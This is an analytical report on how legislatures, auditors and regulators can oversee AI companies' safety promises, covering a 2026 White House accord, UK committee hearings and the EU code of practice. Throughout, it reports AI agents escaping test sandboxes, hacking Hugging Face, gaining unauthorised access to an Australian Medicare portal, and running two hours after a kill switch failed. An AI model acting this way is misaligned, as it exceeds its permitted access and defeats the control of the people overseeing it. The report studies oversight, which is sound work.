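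Congress still had to pass the defence bill. It had passed one every year for half a century, but Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* reported that support looked weak this time. If Congress did not finish before the new members took office in January, the sponsors would have to start again.

For the most powerful chips, a ban is a much stronger check than the review Mast first proposed. Congress has to enact it only once, and after that no one can export the chips unless the president persuades Congress to change the law. But when the 18-month ban expired, sales could resume under ordinary licensing unless Congress had passed a new law, which the president could veto.

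A ban also requires Congress to choose a technical threshold that may become outdated as chips improve. The Senate bill would have let the Commerce Department revise the thresholds starting two years after a required strategy report, if officials from several agencies agreed and consulted Congress first. That is reasonable, but it would have given back to the executive branch some of the discretion that the ban took away.

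The H200 itself could remain in the weaker part of the system, which would require a certification and a waiting period but perhaps no vote. Supporters of the sales argue that tight conditions can protect security without giving up the Chinese market to competitors. Congress could at least examine that argument for each licence before the chips shipped, which it could not do in 2026.

### Trade mandates before negotiation

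With trade agreements, Congress can shape a deal earlier and still vote on it at the end. Under trade promotion authority, Congress sets objectives before talks begin and requires the president to consult it during them. If he does, Congress promises to vote on the finished agreement by a deadline, without amending it. The president needs a majority in both houses, and senators cannot prolong the debate.

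This gives Congress influence even after an agreement is signed. The United States, Mexico and Canada signed their new trade agreement in November 2018. Members of Congress were formally barred from amending it, but the president needed their votes, and House Democrats refused to take it up until the governments strengthened its labour rules and removed some protections for drug companies. The three countries signed those changes in December 2019, and the House approved the agreement nine days later by 385 votes to 41.

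A promised quick vote is not guaranteed, because each house can change its own rules. President George W. Bush submitted a trade agreement with Colombia in April 2008, and the House voted within days to suspend the deadline for a vote. Congress did not approve the agreement until 2011.

Presidents can also do without the mandate, the last of which expired in 2021. Since then, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional and Executive Authority Over Foreign Trade Agreements* (2025), there has been a shift towards smaller trade deals that Congress never specifically approved and non-binding arrangements such as the 2025 deals with Britain and the EU. Congress cannot easily forbid this on the executive's reading of the Constitution. Justice Department lawyers accept that Congress may offer a fast vote in return for following its objectives, the report notes, but insist that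 the president may turn down the offer and negotiate as he likes.

A mandate for AI negotiations would therefore work best where the president needs new legislation. An agreement that required American developers to accept foreign inspectors would probably need it, and Congress could set conditions in advance for passing it. In the dialogue with China, the president can exchange information about AI incidents without changing any law, so a guaranteed vote would be worth little to him.

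### Italian decree-laws

Italy lets its government act first, but the action expires unless parliament approves it. Under Article 77 of the constitution, the government can issue a decree with the force of law in extraordinary cases of necessity and urgency. It must present the decree to parliament the same day. If parliament does not convert it into an ordinary law within 60 days, the decree loses its effect retroactively.

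This requires the government to win a majority in the legislature but lets it act first. It would suit an AI incident channel, which two governments might need immediately. The channel could open at once and would close after 60 days unless the legislature approved it. The provisional training cap discussed earlier would work in much the same way, with a longer deadline.

Italian governments soon got around the deadline by issuing a new decree with much the same content whenever one was about to lapse, and some measures stayed in force for years without parliament converting them. The Constitutional Court ended this in 1996, ruling that a government could not reissue a lapsed decree unless it had new grounds of urgency or substantially changed the content. Any AI law that borrowed the deadline would need a similar rule, or an executive could sign the same memorandum again every two months.

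Governments still routinely use decrees for matters that are far from emergencies. Parliament can amend a decree while converting it into law, whereas the US Congress cannot amend a finished trade agreement. But the government often makes the vote a confidence vote, so members of its coalition must accept the text or risk bringing down the government. The second chamber to receive the bill may have only a few days left and little chance to change it. The deadline guarantees a decision, but it also lets the government rush parliament.

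A lapse also cannot undo everything done while a decree was in force. In July 1994 Silvio Berlusconi's government issued a decree restricting detention before trial, including for people accused of corruption. It abandoned the decree within days after a public outcry, but prisons had already released many detainees. Under an export licence on the same terms, Nvidia could deliver chips for up to 60 days, and the buyers would keep them even if Congress then let the licence lapse.

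## The White House accord with six AI companies

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of six AI companies signed a one-page agreement on how the companies will control their most advanced models. The commitments are the companies' own, and no outside body had to approve them before or after the signing. The title, White House Accord on Super Intelligence, uses the term that Trump ordered federal agencies to adopt that day instead of "artificial intelligence".

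Before the signing, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped isolated test environments and accessed outside systems, and Anthropic reported similar cases, according to the Indian newspaper Business Standard.

### What the companies agreed to do

Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* lists the signatories as Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Elon Musk of xAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, attended but did not sign, and neither did the leaders of AMD and Palantir.

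Each company agreed to four layers of control, which The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes at length:

1. **Internal controls.** The company monitors its models during training and use, especially for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and makes sure they do not hack into other systems.
2. **An internal team.** Staff check that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
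3. **An outside auditor or evaluator.** An independent firm assesses whether the controls work.
4. **A board committee.** Independent directors receive reports from the internal team and the auditor, and make sure the company fixes what they find.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. The accord has no penalties, supervising agency or certification process, and it does not specify who the auditors will be or what they must test, as Mondaq's *Trump’s AI Accord* points out. The auditor's findings go to the board committee, with no promise to publish them.

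Suppose an auditor finds that a company's monitoring misses half of a model's attempts to reach outside networks, and the board committee tells the internal team to fix the problem. The accord does not clearly prohibit the company from releasing the model in the meantime, keeping the report private and hiring a different auditor the following year.

### Why Congress did not have to see it

A president's agreement with American companies is not a treaty, so the Senate has no vote on it. The Case-Zablocki Act does not apply either, because its rules on non-binding instruments cover deals with foreign governments, international organisations and other foreign entities, and all six signatories are American. A similar accord with a French or Chinese developer might be reportable.

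The State Department had to report its modest memorandum with Armenia to Congress, but no equivalent duty applied to the White House accord, which covered several of the world's leading AI developers. House Speaker Mike Johnson took part in the White House meeting, but the House had no vote on it.

Trump posted the accord on Truth Social, so Congress and the public can read every promise in it. But they cannot see whether the companies keep those promises, and a rule requiring the president to report the accord would not have changed that.

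### Who else can review it

Some outside bodies can still act under laws unrelated to the accord. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can pursue companies that deceive consumers, and state attorneys general have similar powers. Investors can sue a listed company that misleads them. A company that falsely announced that it had hired an independent auditor would risk action from all three.

A weak audit would be harder to challenge under these laws, because the companies promised "robust" controls and "independent" assessments without defining either word. A regulator would struggle to prove that a company had lied about them.

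The companies' promise to meet regularly may raise antitrust concerns, according to *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Crowell & Moring. Plaintiffs have already sued AI developers for allegedly coordinating to "pace" development, so courts may examine the companies' cooperation before its results. An antitrust case could limit what competitors agree to do, but it would not force anyone to carry out an audit.

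### An auditor chosen and paid by the company

The outside auditor is the accord's main addition to what companies already do. Many developers had internal safety teams before September, and those teams have limited power when executives disagree with them. According to Basu's *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026), the New York Times revealed on the day of the signing that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

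A company that chooses its auditor can choose a lenient one. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, warns that two developers could meet the same commitment with assessments of very different rigour. A company could agree a narrow scope with its auditor, and customers might then mistake a favourable report for an endorsement of the whole system. The company could also hire a firm that helped design the controls under review.

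Desai wants auditors to disclose their commercial ties, explain their methods and undergo outside review of their own work. Her firm sells AI audits, so stricter rules could bring it business, but the commercial pressure she describes is real. Another auditor argues in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) that a credible market protects careful auditors from being undercut by careless ones.

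There is good evidence from another industry that these arrangements matter. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. In an experiment published in 2013, Esther Duflo and three other economists randomly assigned auditors to some of the factories instead. A central fund paid these auditors a fixed fee, and other inspectors rechecked some of their readings. The assigned auditors were about 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories they audited cut their pollution.

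The experiment changed several things at once, so it does not show how much of the improvement came from the method of payment. Pollution is also easier to measure than the safety of an AI model. If anything, that makes the AI case more worrying, because a lenient auditor has more room for judgement and a second inspector would find it harder to prove the auditor wrong.

Financial auditing is a closer comparison. Listed American companies also pay their own auditors, but after the Enron scandal Congress put the board's audit committee in charge of hiring them. It also barred auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to the companies they audit and created a public body to inspect their work. The accord includes a similar board committee but has no equivalent of the other two protections. It also doesn't define an independent director. At Meta, Zuckerberg controls a majority of the shareholder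 votes, so he can decide who sits on the board.

The accord's wording, "auditor or evaluator", would also allow embedded evaluators, outside experts who work inside a company for long periods. They could watch a training run and might spot a problem before release, whereas a visiting auditor would see only the records. But they would depend on the company for daily access and might come to see its staff as colleagues. American bank supervisors have long stationed examiners inside the largest banks, and a 2009 review commissioned by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York found that its supervisors had been too deferential to the banks.

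Copying the Gujarat system for AI would be difficult, since few auditors can test frontier models and developers will not want a randomly chosen firm handling their secrets. A public body could instead approve a list of qualified auditors and let each company choose from it. Companies could also publish a summary of each audit and publicly explain any change of auditor. Neither step would require the government to decide how to test a model.

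### The deadlines set in December

The accord had no timetable until 3 December, when administration officials met the signatories and the White House announced some dates. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), a Reuters story, reports them:

| Deadline | What the companies are to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form the internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a process for putting internal controls in place |
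| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | "Aim to" have the board committee meet to review compliance |

These dates make the accord easier to check. From January, anyone can ask a company whether it has hired an auditor. As of early December, no company appeared to have publicly named an auditor or published an audit under the accord, though the deadlines had not yet passed.

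Under the accord, companies are to hire auditors a month before the minimum standards are due, so an auditor may start work without settled criteria. Board committees are to review compliance only a month after the auditors arrive. That is little time for a serious audit, so the first reviews will probably rest mostly on what the companies' own staff tell the committees.

The companies also set those minimum standards themselves. A company could set a low standard, pass its audit and truthfully report that its controls work as intended. To judge the result, an outsider would need to see the standard as well as the auditor's conclusion.

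### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October Trump created a Super Intelligence Force, led by Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton, to coordinate federal AI policy. Crowell & Moring also name FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson among its leaders. Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent are members too, according to *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026).

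The Force has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities, so its report is due by about 1 February 2027. Trump said it would consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, infrastructure providers and AI companies, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

Clayton has described a tougher role for the government than the accord does. In a television interview on 17 October, he said Americans want to know "the government is the cop on the beat", according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). He said developers are responsible if their products hack websites, and that the Force was working on how companies should report incidents. The Force was also considering making those reports mandatory, according to MeriTalk.

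Clayton gave the example of Anthropic's agents, which had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website during tests. He said officials immediately told Anthropic to help the organisations affected and prevent a repeat. Informal pressure like this can work quickly, particularly on companies that want government contracts or export licences. But it depends on officials learning of the incident, and a later administration could stop applying it.

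The Force is also questionable as an outside reviewer. It is independent of the companies, but its members work for the president who signed the accord and calls it a success. The Force received no new legal power to inspect or fine developers when it was created. Agencies such as the FTC and the Justice Department have enforcement powers, but only under existing laws.

The Justice Department now has its own task force, which will organise the department's AI cases and serve as its main contact with the Force. The task force's work includes guidance on judging companies' compliance measures, according to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*. That guidance could give the audits some legal weight if prosecutors took them into account. But the memorandum that created the task force emphasises protecting American AI from misuse by foreign states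 and criminals, and it does not make the department responsible for enforcing the accord.

Trump also said in September that he was considering a 10-member committee to oversee AI safety, but he did not name any members or explain how it would work.

### The White House commitments of 2023

Five of the six companies had already made voluntary commitments to the White House in 2023. The exception was xAI, which Musk founded that year. President Biden announced the first commitments in July 2023, from seven developers including Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic. Eight more companies, including Nvidia, joined in September. Microsoft and Palantir made the 2023 commitments but did not sign the 2026 accord.

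The companies promised to have internal and external experts test new models before release, protect the models' weights from theft, and make it easier for outsiders to report security flaws. They also promised to publish reports on the abilities and limits of significant new models. These promises applied mainly to models more powerful than those already on the market.

The 2026 accord reaches further into a company's internal work than the earlier promises did, because it covers training as well as release and gives directors a specific job. But the earlier promises were in one respect easier for outsiders to check, because anyone could see whether a new model came with a public report, even if they could not tell whether the report was complete. Outsiders have no similar way to check whether a board committee has discussed an audit in private.

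The companies intended the 2023 commitments to last until regulations covered much the same issues. In October 2023 Biden issued an executive order that required developers of the most powerful models to report safety test results to the government. Trump revoked it on his first day back in office, in January 2025. Because Congress had not written the commitments into law, a new president could remove the main federal requirement built on them without a vote or the companies' agreement.

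### The argument over self-policing

In *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, Robles (2026) reports that Vance presented the accord as reflecting a preference for working with AI companies over regulating them. Trump praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing", called the accord "morally binding" and argued that the United States must stay ahead of China.

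A more practical argument for a voluntary agreement is also that developers understand their models better than regulators do. Detailed technical rules could become obsolete as the models change, while audits can adapt more easily. A voluntary agreement can also begin at once. Six rival companies accepted a common outline in a single day, which is more than Congress had achieved, and Congress might take years to pass a law.

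Critics reply that the companies have strong reasons to go easy on themselves. Senator Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, argues that technology executives cannot reliably police their own businesses (Associated Press, *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms*, 2026). Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which supports compulsory audits for all frontier developers, told the Associated Press that oversight is getting harder as models grow more powerful, because it is harder to understand why they act as they do.

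Amodei and David Sacks, one of Trump's AI advisers, disagree about how much the accord achieved. Amodei called it only "a start", while Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

The administration has a good case against writing detailed safety tests into a statute, but that case is much weaker against compulsory audits. A law can require an independent audit and a published summary while leaving the technical methods to experts. Such a law would also cover companies that never signed the accord.

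### Turning the accord into law

The signatories agreed that over time "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". Legislation would be a form of later approval, in which Congress could endorse, strengthen or replace the companies' promises. But Congress is not obliged to act, and if it doesn't, the accord remains voluntary.

The closest match is the FRONTIER Act, which the Republican representative Jay Obernolte introduced in June 2026, before the accord existed. By mid-November it had 11 co-sponsors from both parties, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). It would require developers to undergo independent audits, assess safety continually and report incidents.

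The bill would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk". This power would cover development and internal use as well as public release, which matters because several of the 2026 incidents happened during testing. The threshold is high, and twenty incomplete visa applications would fall far short of it, so addressing most problems would depend on the audits and incident reports.

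Other members of Congress want to go further. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed banning superintelligence and pausing advanced AI development until a new agency exists. Representative Ted Lieu plans a bill requiring companies to keep the technical ability to shut their systems down. Senator Maria Cantwell's framework would require prompt reports of serious incidents, including safeguard failures and loss of control over AI agents.

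Democrats will control both houses from January 2027, but they have not agreed on a bill. One unresolved question is whether a federal law should override state laws, some of which already require audits. If Congress wrote the accord into law without fixing its present gaps and overrode stricter state rules, outside oversight could become weaker.

The FRONTIER Act will expire with the old Congress unless it passes first, so its supporters would probably have to reintroduce it. Democrats would need up to four Republican senators to end debate on a bill, and then either Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto. A bill limited to the accord's four layers would have the best chance, since Trump would have to explain why he was rejecting steps he had already signed. Rules on choosing auditors and publishing their findings would be harder to pass, because neither he nor the companies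 have agreed to them.

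## Parliamentary hearings on what AI companies promised

The British Parliament has no vote on AI companies' safety promises, but its members can ask a company in public whether it kept its promises. They can ask, for example, about the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which sixteen developers made in May 2024 at a summit in Seoul hosted by Britain and South Korea.

### The Seoul commitments

The signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI from the United States, Mistral AI from France, Samsung from South Korea and Zhipu AI from China. A few others, including Nvidia, joined later. Each company promised to:

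- assess the risks of its frontier models before release and, where appropriate, before and during training;
- set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless the company reduced them;
- not develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the risks below those thresholds;
- publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025;
- be open about how it did all this, and explain what part, if any, outsiders played.

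Under the third promise, each company chooses its own thresholds and judges whether a model has crossed them, so the promise is less strict than it sounds. The promise of openness exempts information that would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets. Companies should share fuller details with trusted bodies such as their home governments, "as appropriate". Most signatories are based outside Britain, so the text gives the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) no particular right to see their models.

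The commitments are voluntary. They set no deadline for reporting on an individual model, and they give nobody the job of investigating a complaint.

### The dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro

At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, developers agreed to submit new models to the British institute for testing. Six months later, the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee said in *We must fundamentally change the way we think about Artificial Intelligence* that it was concerned by suggestions that some developers had not given the institute access. The committee asked the next government to name any company that had refused and to report the company's reasons.

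In August 2025, 60 MPs and peers accused Google of breaking the Seoul commitments, in an open letter organised by the campaign group PauseAI UK. Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public on 25 March. It published a short safety summary about three weeks later and more detail in late April. Google said it had not published the summary sooner because the March version was experimental. The MPs and peers asked Google to count a model as deployed once the public can use it, and to set dates for future safety reports.

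Google replied that it was meeting its commitments. It said its models, Gemini 2.5 among them, went through rigorous checks, including by AISI and other outside testers. In its statement, Google did not say when AISI had done its testing.

The parliamentarians had a good point about openness. If a company can call a public release an experiment and publish the safety results later, its promise of openness does little for people when they start using the model. It is harder to show that Google broke its word, because the commitments require publication but set no deadline. Google could reasonably claim that it had complied late. Nobody had the authority to settle the dispute, and the parliamentarians had no chance to ask a follow-up question because they had raised the issue by letter.

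### Preparing for the October 2026 session

A year later MPs had more serious incidents to ask about. In July 2026 OpenAI agents escaped the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. In September Chi Onwurah, who chairs the science committee, wrote to the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, to ask whether the companies' voluntary commitments were still sufficient and whether the rules on reporting such incidents were adequate (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026).

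That month, the Liberal Democrat leader, Ed Davey, asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, in the Commons about a Financial Times report that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from AISI. Burnham replied that AI posed risks to national security but could also make the country safer, according to LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’*. A Cabinet Office spokesperson said that AISI worked closely with Anthropic and had just tested an OpenAI model. Neither Burnham nor the spokesperson said whether AISI had received the Anthropic model.

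Even AISI was hard to arrange a meeting with. Liam Byrne, the chair of the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, complained to AISI's director that it had left a July request for a meeting unconfirmed for almost two months. He said AISI then offered a date when MPs would be away for the party conferences (Byrne, 2026, *Business and Trade Committee meeting*).

On 22 September Byrne's committee wrote to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. The committee's announcement, *Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic invited to appear before Business Committee* (2026), calls the letters invitations, though some news reports said it had summoned the companies. The companies had a week to confirm they would attend, and the committee asked for written answers beforehand, according to LBC's *Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to face MPs amid AI safety concerns*.

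The ten questions covered compulsory safety tests, AISI's access to models and training data, and the personal liability of executives who approve a release, according to Infobae's *OpenAI y Anthropic le pidieron al Parlamento británico que los regule* (2026). Asking for written answers was sensible, because the agenda allowed only an hour for all four companies. Answering every question aloud would have left each company about 90 seconds per answer.

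### What MPs heard on 13 October

The published agenda, *AI adoption, safety and governance* (2026), listed critics of the industry first, including former OpenAI employees Daniel Kokotajlo and Steven Adler. The companies came next, followed by AISI and senior civil servants. This order let MPs put the former employees' evidence to the companies straight away.

The former employees questioned the industry's safety culture and described commercial pressure, restrictive contracts and financial reasons for staff to keep quiet, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*. Companies are unlikely to volunteer this kind of information. But former staff may not know what has changed since they left, so it helped that current representatives were there to respond.

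The companies disagreed about whether Britain needs binding rules:

- Lord Booth-Smith of Anthropic said that rules should be compulsory and that voluntary commitments were not enough.
- Tom Duff Gordon of OpenAI wanted some compulsory elements, starting with incident reports, and an international convention. He did not think voluntary commitments were a good long-term plan for the most advanced models.
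- Owen Larter of Google DeepMind, asked directly whether he supported a binding framework, said that the company's priority was working on standards.
- Rob Sherman of Meta pointed out that Britain already has regulators for particular sectors.

Byrne told Wired that he wanted to expose these differences and show that voluntary self-regulation could not be trusted. He evidently had a conclusion in mind before the companies spoke. But their answers are on the record, and anyone can compare them with what the companies say when ministers propose a bill.

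AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, said that it does not certify, approve or reject models, and he accepted that it cannot stop a company from releasing a model that AISI considers dangerous. Cat Little, the most senior civil servant at the Cabinet Office, agreed that the whole system was voluntary for the moment.

Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights had already reported in September that regulators could neither test models before release nor block them, according to ITPro's *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*. But ministers will find it harder to present AISI's testing as a safeguard on releases now that AISI's own director has explained that the institute has no power over them.

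### The promise to withdraw a dangerous model

MPs also asked what the companies would do if AISI or an intelligence agency (MI5, MI6 or GCHQ) warned them about a model. TVN24's *Deklaracja OpenAI i Anthropic w sprawie niebezpiecznych modeli AI* reports that Duff Gordon said OpenAI would check the warning immediately and give it the highest priority. Duff Gordon added that if OpenAI controlled the model, it could pause training or deployment, or decide not to release it. Booth-Smith went further, saying Anthropic would take a model off the market if any of the agencies gave convincing evidence that it was dangerous.

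Both men qualified the promise by saying that other companies sometimes host the models on their own infrastructure, and the developer may not be able to switch those copies off. To judge how much the promise covers, an MP would need a list of who hosts each model and what the contracts let the developer do in an emergency.

The company also decides whether the evidence is convincing. Suppose AISI found that a model could help an amateur make a biological weapon, and the developer replied that its filters would block the dangerous answers. The developer could keep selling the model during the dispute without breaking its promise. AISI needs access to a model to collect any evidence, and that access is voluntary too.

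British law limits the force of what companies tell parliamentary committees. The Bill of Rights of 1689 stops courts from questioning what people say in parliamentary proceedings, including evidence to committees, so a customer could not normally sue a company over misleading evidence to MPs. This protection lets witnesses speak freely, but it leaves Parliament to deal with a broken promise. A company that wanted to be legally bound by its promise could repeat it in a contract with the government.

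### What changed after the session

On 14 October the committee announced a long-term inquiry that will track commitments and return to unanswered questions, according to *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). Five weeks later it published *Guardrails for growth* (2026), which identifies ten gaps in Britain's safeguards, including the lack of statutory access to models and the lack of any power to stop an unsafe one.

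The committee wants a bill in the next parliamentary session and a new regulator separate from AISI. The regulator could pause risky training, delay or ban a release and suspend a service. According to the Society for Computers & Law's summary of the report, ministers would decide which risks are acceptable, AISI would supply technical evidence and the regulator would enforce the rules. The developer of a dangerous model would no longer make the final judgement about it.

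A change in what the companies did is harder to find. Duff Gordon told MPs that OpenAI had scrapped the release of its latest model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it "didn't refuse enough" and its alignment had not progressed far enough. He cited this as evidence that the company was not "racing to the bottom", according to LBC's *OpenAI ‘not racing to the bottom’ on AI safety, MPs told*. But OpenAI had made that decision by the end of September, about two weeks before the session. It had already been invited by then, but there had also been a series of embarrassing incidents, and nothing public suggests that MPs were decisive.

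The cause is just as unclear in a second case. On 30 November Anthropic announced a six-week delay to the next stage of developing its latest model, to strengthen its safety. Burnham gave evidence to the Liaison Committee that day, and he had spoken to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, two days earlier, according to WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*. The announcement may have had nothing to do with either event. If British pressure played a part, the private call seems a more likely cause than a hearing seven weeks before.

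### The Medicare portal in Australia

Hearings tend to work better on simple questions of fact, such as who knew what and when. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to an Australian government portal for statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese disclosed the incident on 23 September, according to *AI Round-Up* (2026), a monthly news summary by the law firm Fladgate.

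The public therefore waited about three months, but that gap alone does not show who was slow. OpenAI might not have noticed the access until September, in which case the remedy is better monitoring. It might have noticed in June and said nothing, which a legal deadline for reporting would address. Or it might have told officials who kept the matter to themselves, which would be a problem for the government to fix.

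A committee can settle this by asking both sides for dated messages, which its members can read without technical training. Some of the evidence may have to stay private, since a public account of how the agent got in could help another intruder. But then nobody outside the committee can later compare a company's conduct with what it told the committee. Publishing the dates and withholding the method would avoid most of that problem.

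### Getting executives to attend

Commons committees can order people in Britain to attend and to hand over documents. Enforcement is weak, because the House of Commons has not fined anyone since 1666 and no longer imprisons people for defying it. An order also has no practical force against people who stay abroad, and the chief executives of most leading AI companies live outside Britain. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg repeatedly declined to give evidence to the Commons culture committee about Facebook. The committee and legislators from eight other countries instead questioned one of his executives, who sat next to an empty chair left for Zuckerberg.

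The four companies came voluntarily in October 2026, but they sent policy specialists. These witnesses can explain a company's position on regulation, but they probably don't decide whether to release a model. Anthropic's witness, Booth-Smith, also sits in the House of Lords, and a Commons committee cannot order a peer to attend. If he had refused, the committee would have had to summon someone else from the company.

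New York City Council took a tougher approach a week earlier. Its speaker, Julie Menin, said in Ya Libnan's *AI researcher warns ‘we are racing to build and grow our own* (2026) that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google agreed to appear only after the council threatened them with subpoenas. Representatives of those three companies and Meta testified under oath. SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, did not appear despite a subpoena.

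The threat persuaded people to attend, but Menin did not get the answers she wanted. She asked each company to estimate the risk of a catastrophe. OpenAI's Morgan Dwyer said she didn't know and that even a 1 percent chance would be unacceptable, an answer Menin called "flippant at best", according to the Associated Press's *AI Insiders Voice Alarms to NYC Council* (2026).

That may be a little unfair to Dwyer. Nobody can reliably calculate the number, and she went on to say that companies should not train a model unless they can make "an extremely strong case" that it will stay under human control. This standard is arguably more useful than a percentage, because it covers training as well as release and doesn't depend on an intelligence agency finding a problem first. A legislator could reasonably ask to see that case for OpenAI's next model.

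### Testing a technical claim

The main difficulty for legislators is getting to see the evidence. After the Hugging Face attack, US representative Greg Casar asked OpenAI for its logs, the detailed records of what its systems had done. OpenAI replied on 31 August without releasing them, and Greg Casar's office (2026) published a second letter calling the reply insufficient. Without the logs, Casar had to rely mainly on OpenAI's account of its own failure.

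OpenAI told Casar and a colleague, Doris Matsui, that its engineers were building automated shutdown systems. But the company had already described that work publicly, as The Next Web (2026) notes, so the letter drew out little new information. In the meantime, an automated alert called in staff, who would pause the activity unless they could establish within 30 minutes that the alert was false.

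A claim this specific can at least be checked. According to Fladgate, an automated kill switch failed in another incident on 20 September, apparently also at OpenAI, and the model ran for more than two hours until engineers stopped it by hand. MPs don't need to understand the software to ask whether staff had a good reason for taking so long or whether the alert came late.

British parliamentary committees can get help with harder questions by appointing specialist advisers, examining documents in private, and putting a company's claims to AISI's staff, who have tested many of the models. But AISI relies on the companies for access, so it has a reason to be tactful about them in public. A legal right of access would make it easier for its staff to speak frankly.

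### Publicity and the threat of law

There is still a good argument that a parliament can influence companies without a veto. Many of the Seoul signatories published safety frameworks although no law required it, presumably in part because governments and journalists were watching for them. A company that has told MPs it would withdraw a dangerous model would badly damage its reputation if it then ignored a warning from MI5, and reputation probably matters even more to a company that sells to governments and banks. Hearings can also be arranged quickly; the October session took only three weeks.

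Publicity works less well when the public cannot see the breach. Everyone could see that Gemini 2.5 Pro came out without a safety report, but MPs might never learn that a company had restricted AISI's access. Whistleblower protection, one of the ten gaps in the committee's report, is therefore very important to a parliament that relies on hearings.

The threat of law also has to be believable, and in Britain it has been weak. Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding rules for the handful of companies developing the most powerful models. LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025) criticised the government for not having introduced a bill more than a year after the election. Byrne said after the October session that officials had admitted the government still had not decided how or when to act.

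Ministers have one relevant bill under way. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would require organisations to report serious cyberattacks within 24 hours and covers essential services, data centres and managed IT providers, according to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*. The reporting requirement would help after an attack on a hospital, but it seems less suited to the events that worried MPs most, in which a developer's own model misbehaves during a test.

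The government's tone has changed more than its plans. On 30 November Burnham read MPs part of a letter in which AISI said it believed, with great uncertainty, that AI's abilities could advance faster than people's ability to control them. He also announced a Cabinet committee on AI, according to LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules*. Governments normally reply to select committee reports within two months, so a reply to the proposal for a regulator is due by mid-January 2027.

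The threat of legislation will affect companies differently. OpenAI and Anthropic asked for some binding rules, so threatening them with compulsory incident reports gives them little reason to concede anything. A regulator that could halt a training run would restrict them far more, and their response to that proposal will be a better test of what they told MPs.

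## Company safety frameworks under the EU code and US state laws

A company can keep every promise in its safety framework and still run unacceptable risks if it promised too little. An outside body therefore has to judge whether the framework is adequate and check whether the company followed it. The European Union gives its regulators some power to do both. California can punish a company for breaking its own framework but lets the company decide most of what the framework contains.

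### How the EU wrote its code

The EU's AI Act of 2024 places duties on companies that provide general-purpose AI models, which can perform many kinds of task. Providers of the most advanced models must assess and reduce "systemic risks", such as large cyberattacks or the loss of human control, and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 calculations.

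These duties are brief, so the Act called for a code of practice to explain how a company could meet them. The code provides this guidance until formal European standards are ready, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*. Thirteen independent experts led the drafting, which began in September 2024 and drew comments from about 1,000 companies, academics, campaign groups and others. They finished on 10 July 2025, more than two months after the Act's deadline.

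The code has chapters on transparency and copyright for every provider, and one on safety and security for providers of the most advanced models. A company that signs the safety chapter promises to:

- write a safety framework and give an unredacted copy to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models;
- define which levels of risk it will accept, and go ahead with a model only if the risks stay within them;
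- send the AI Office a report on each model's risks and safeguards, normally by the time it releases the model;
- report serious incidents within two to 15 days, depending on the harm.

The company still chooses its own risk levels, as it did under the Seoul commitments, but it now has to explain them to a regulator.

A framework must also describe who inside the company is responsible for risk. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) divides this responsibility into four jobs: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring the work, and providing assurance that the work is sound. It also includes a detailed checklist for companies. This allocation of responsibility partly overlaps with the internal teams and board committees in the White House accord, but the AI Office can ask a company to show that its arrangements exist.

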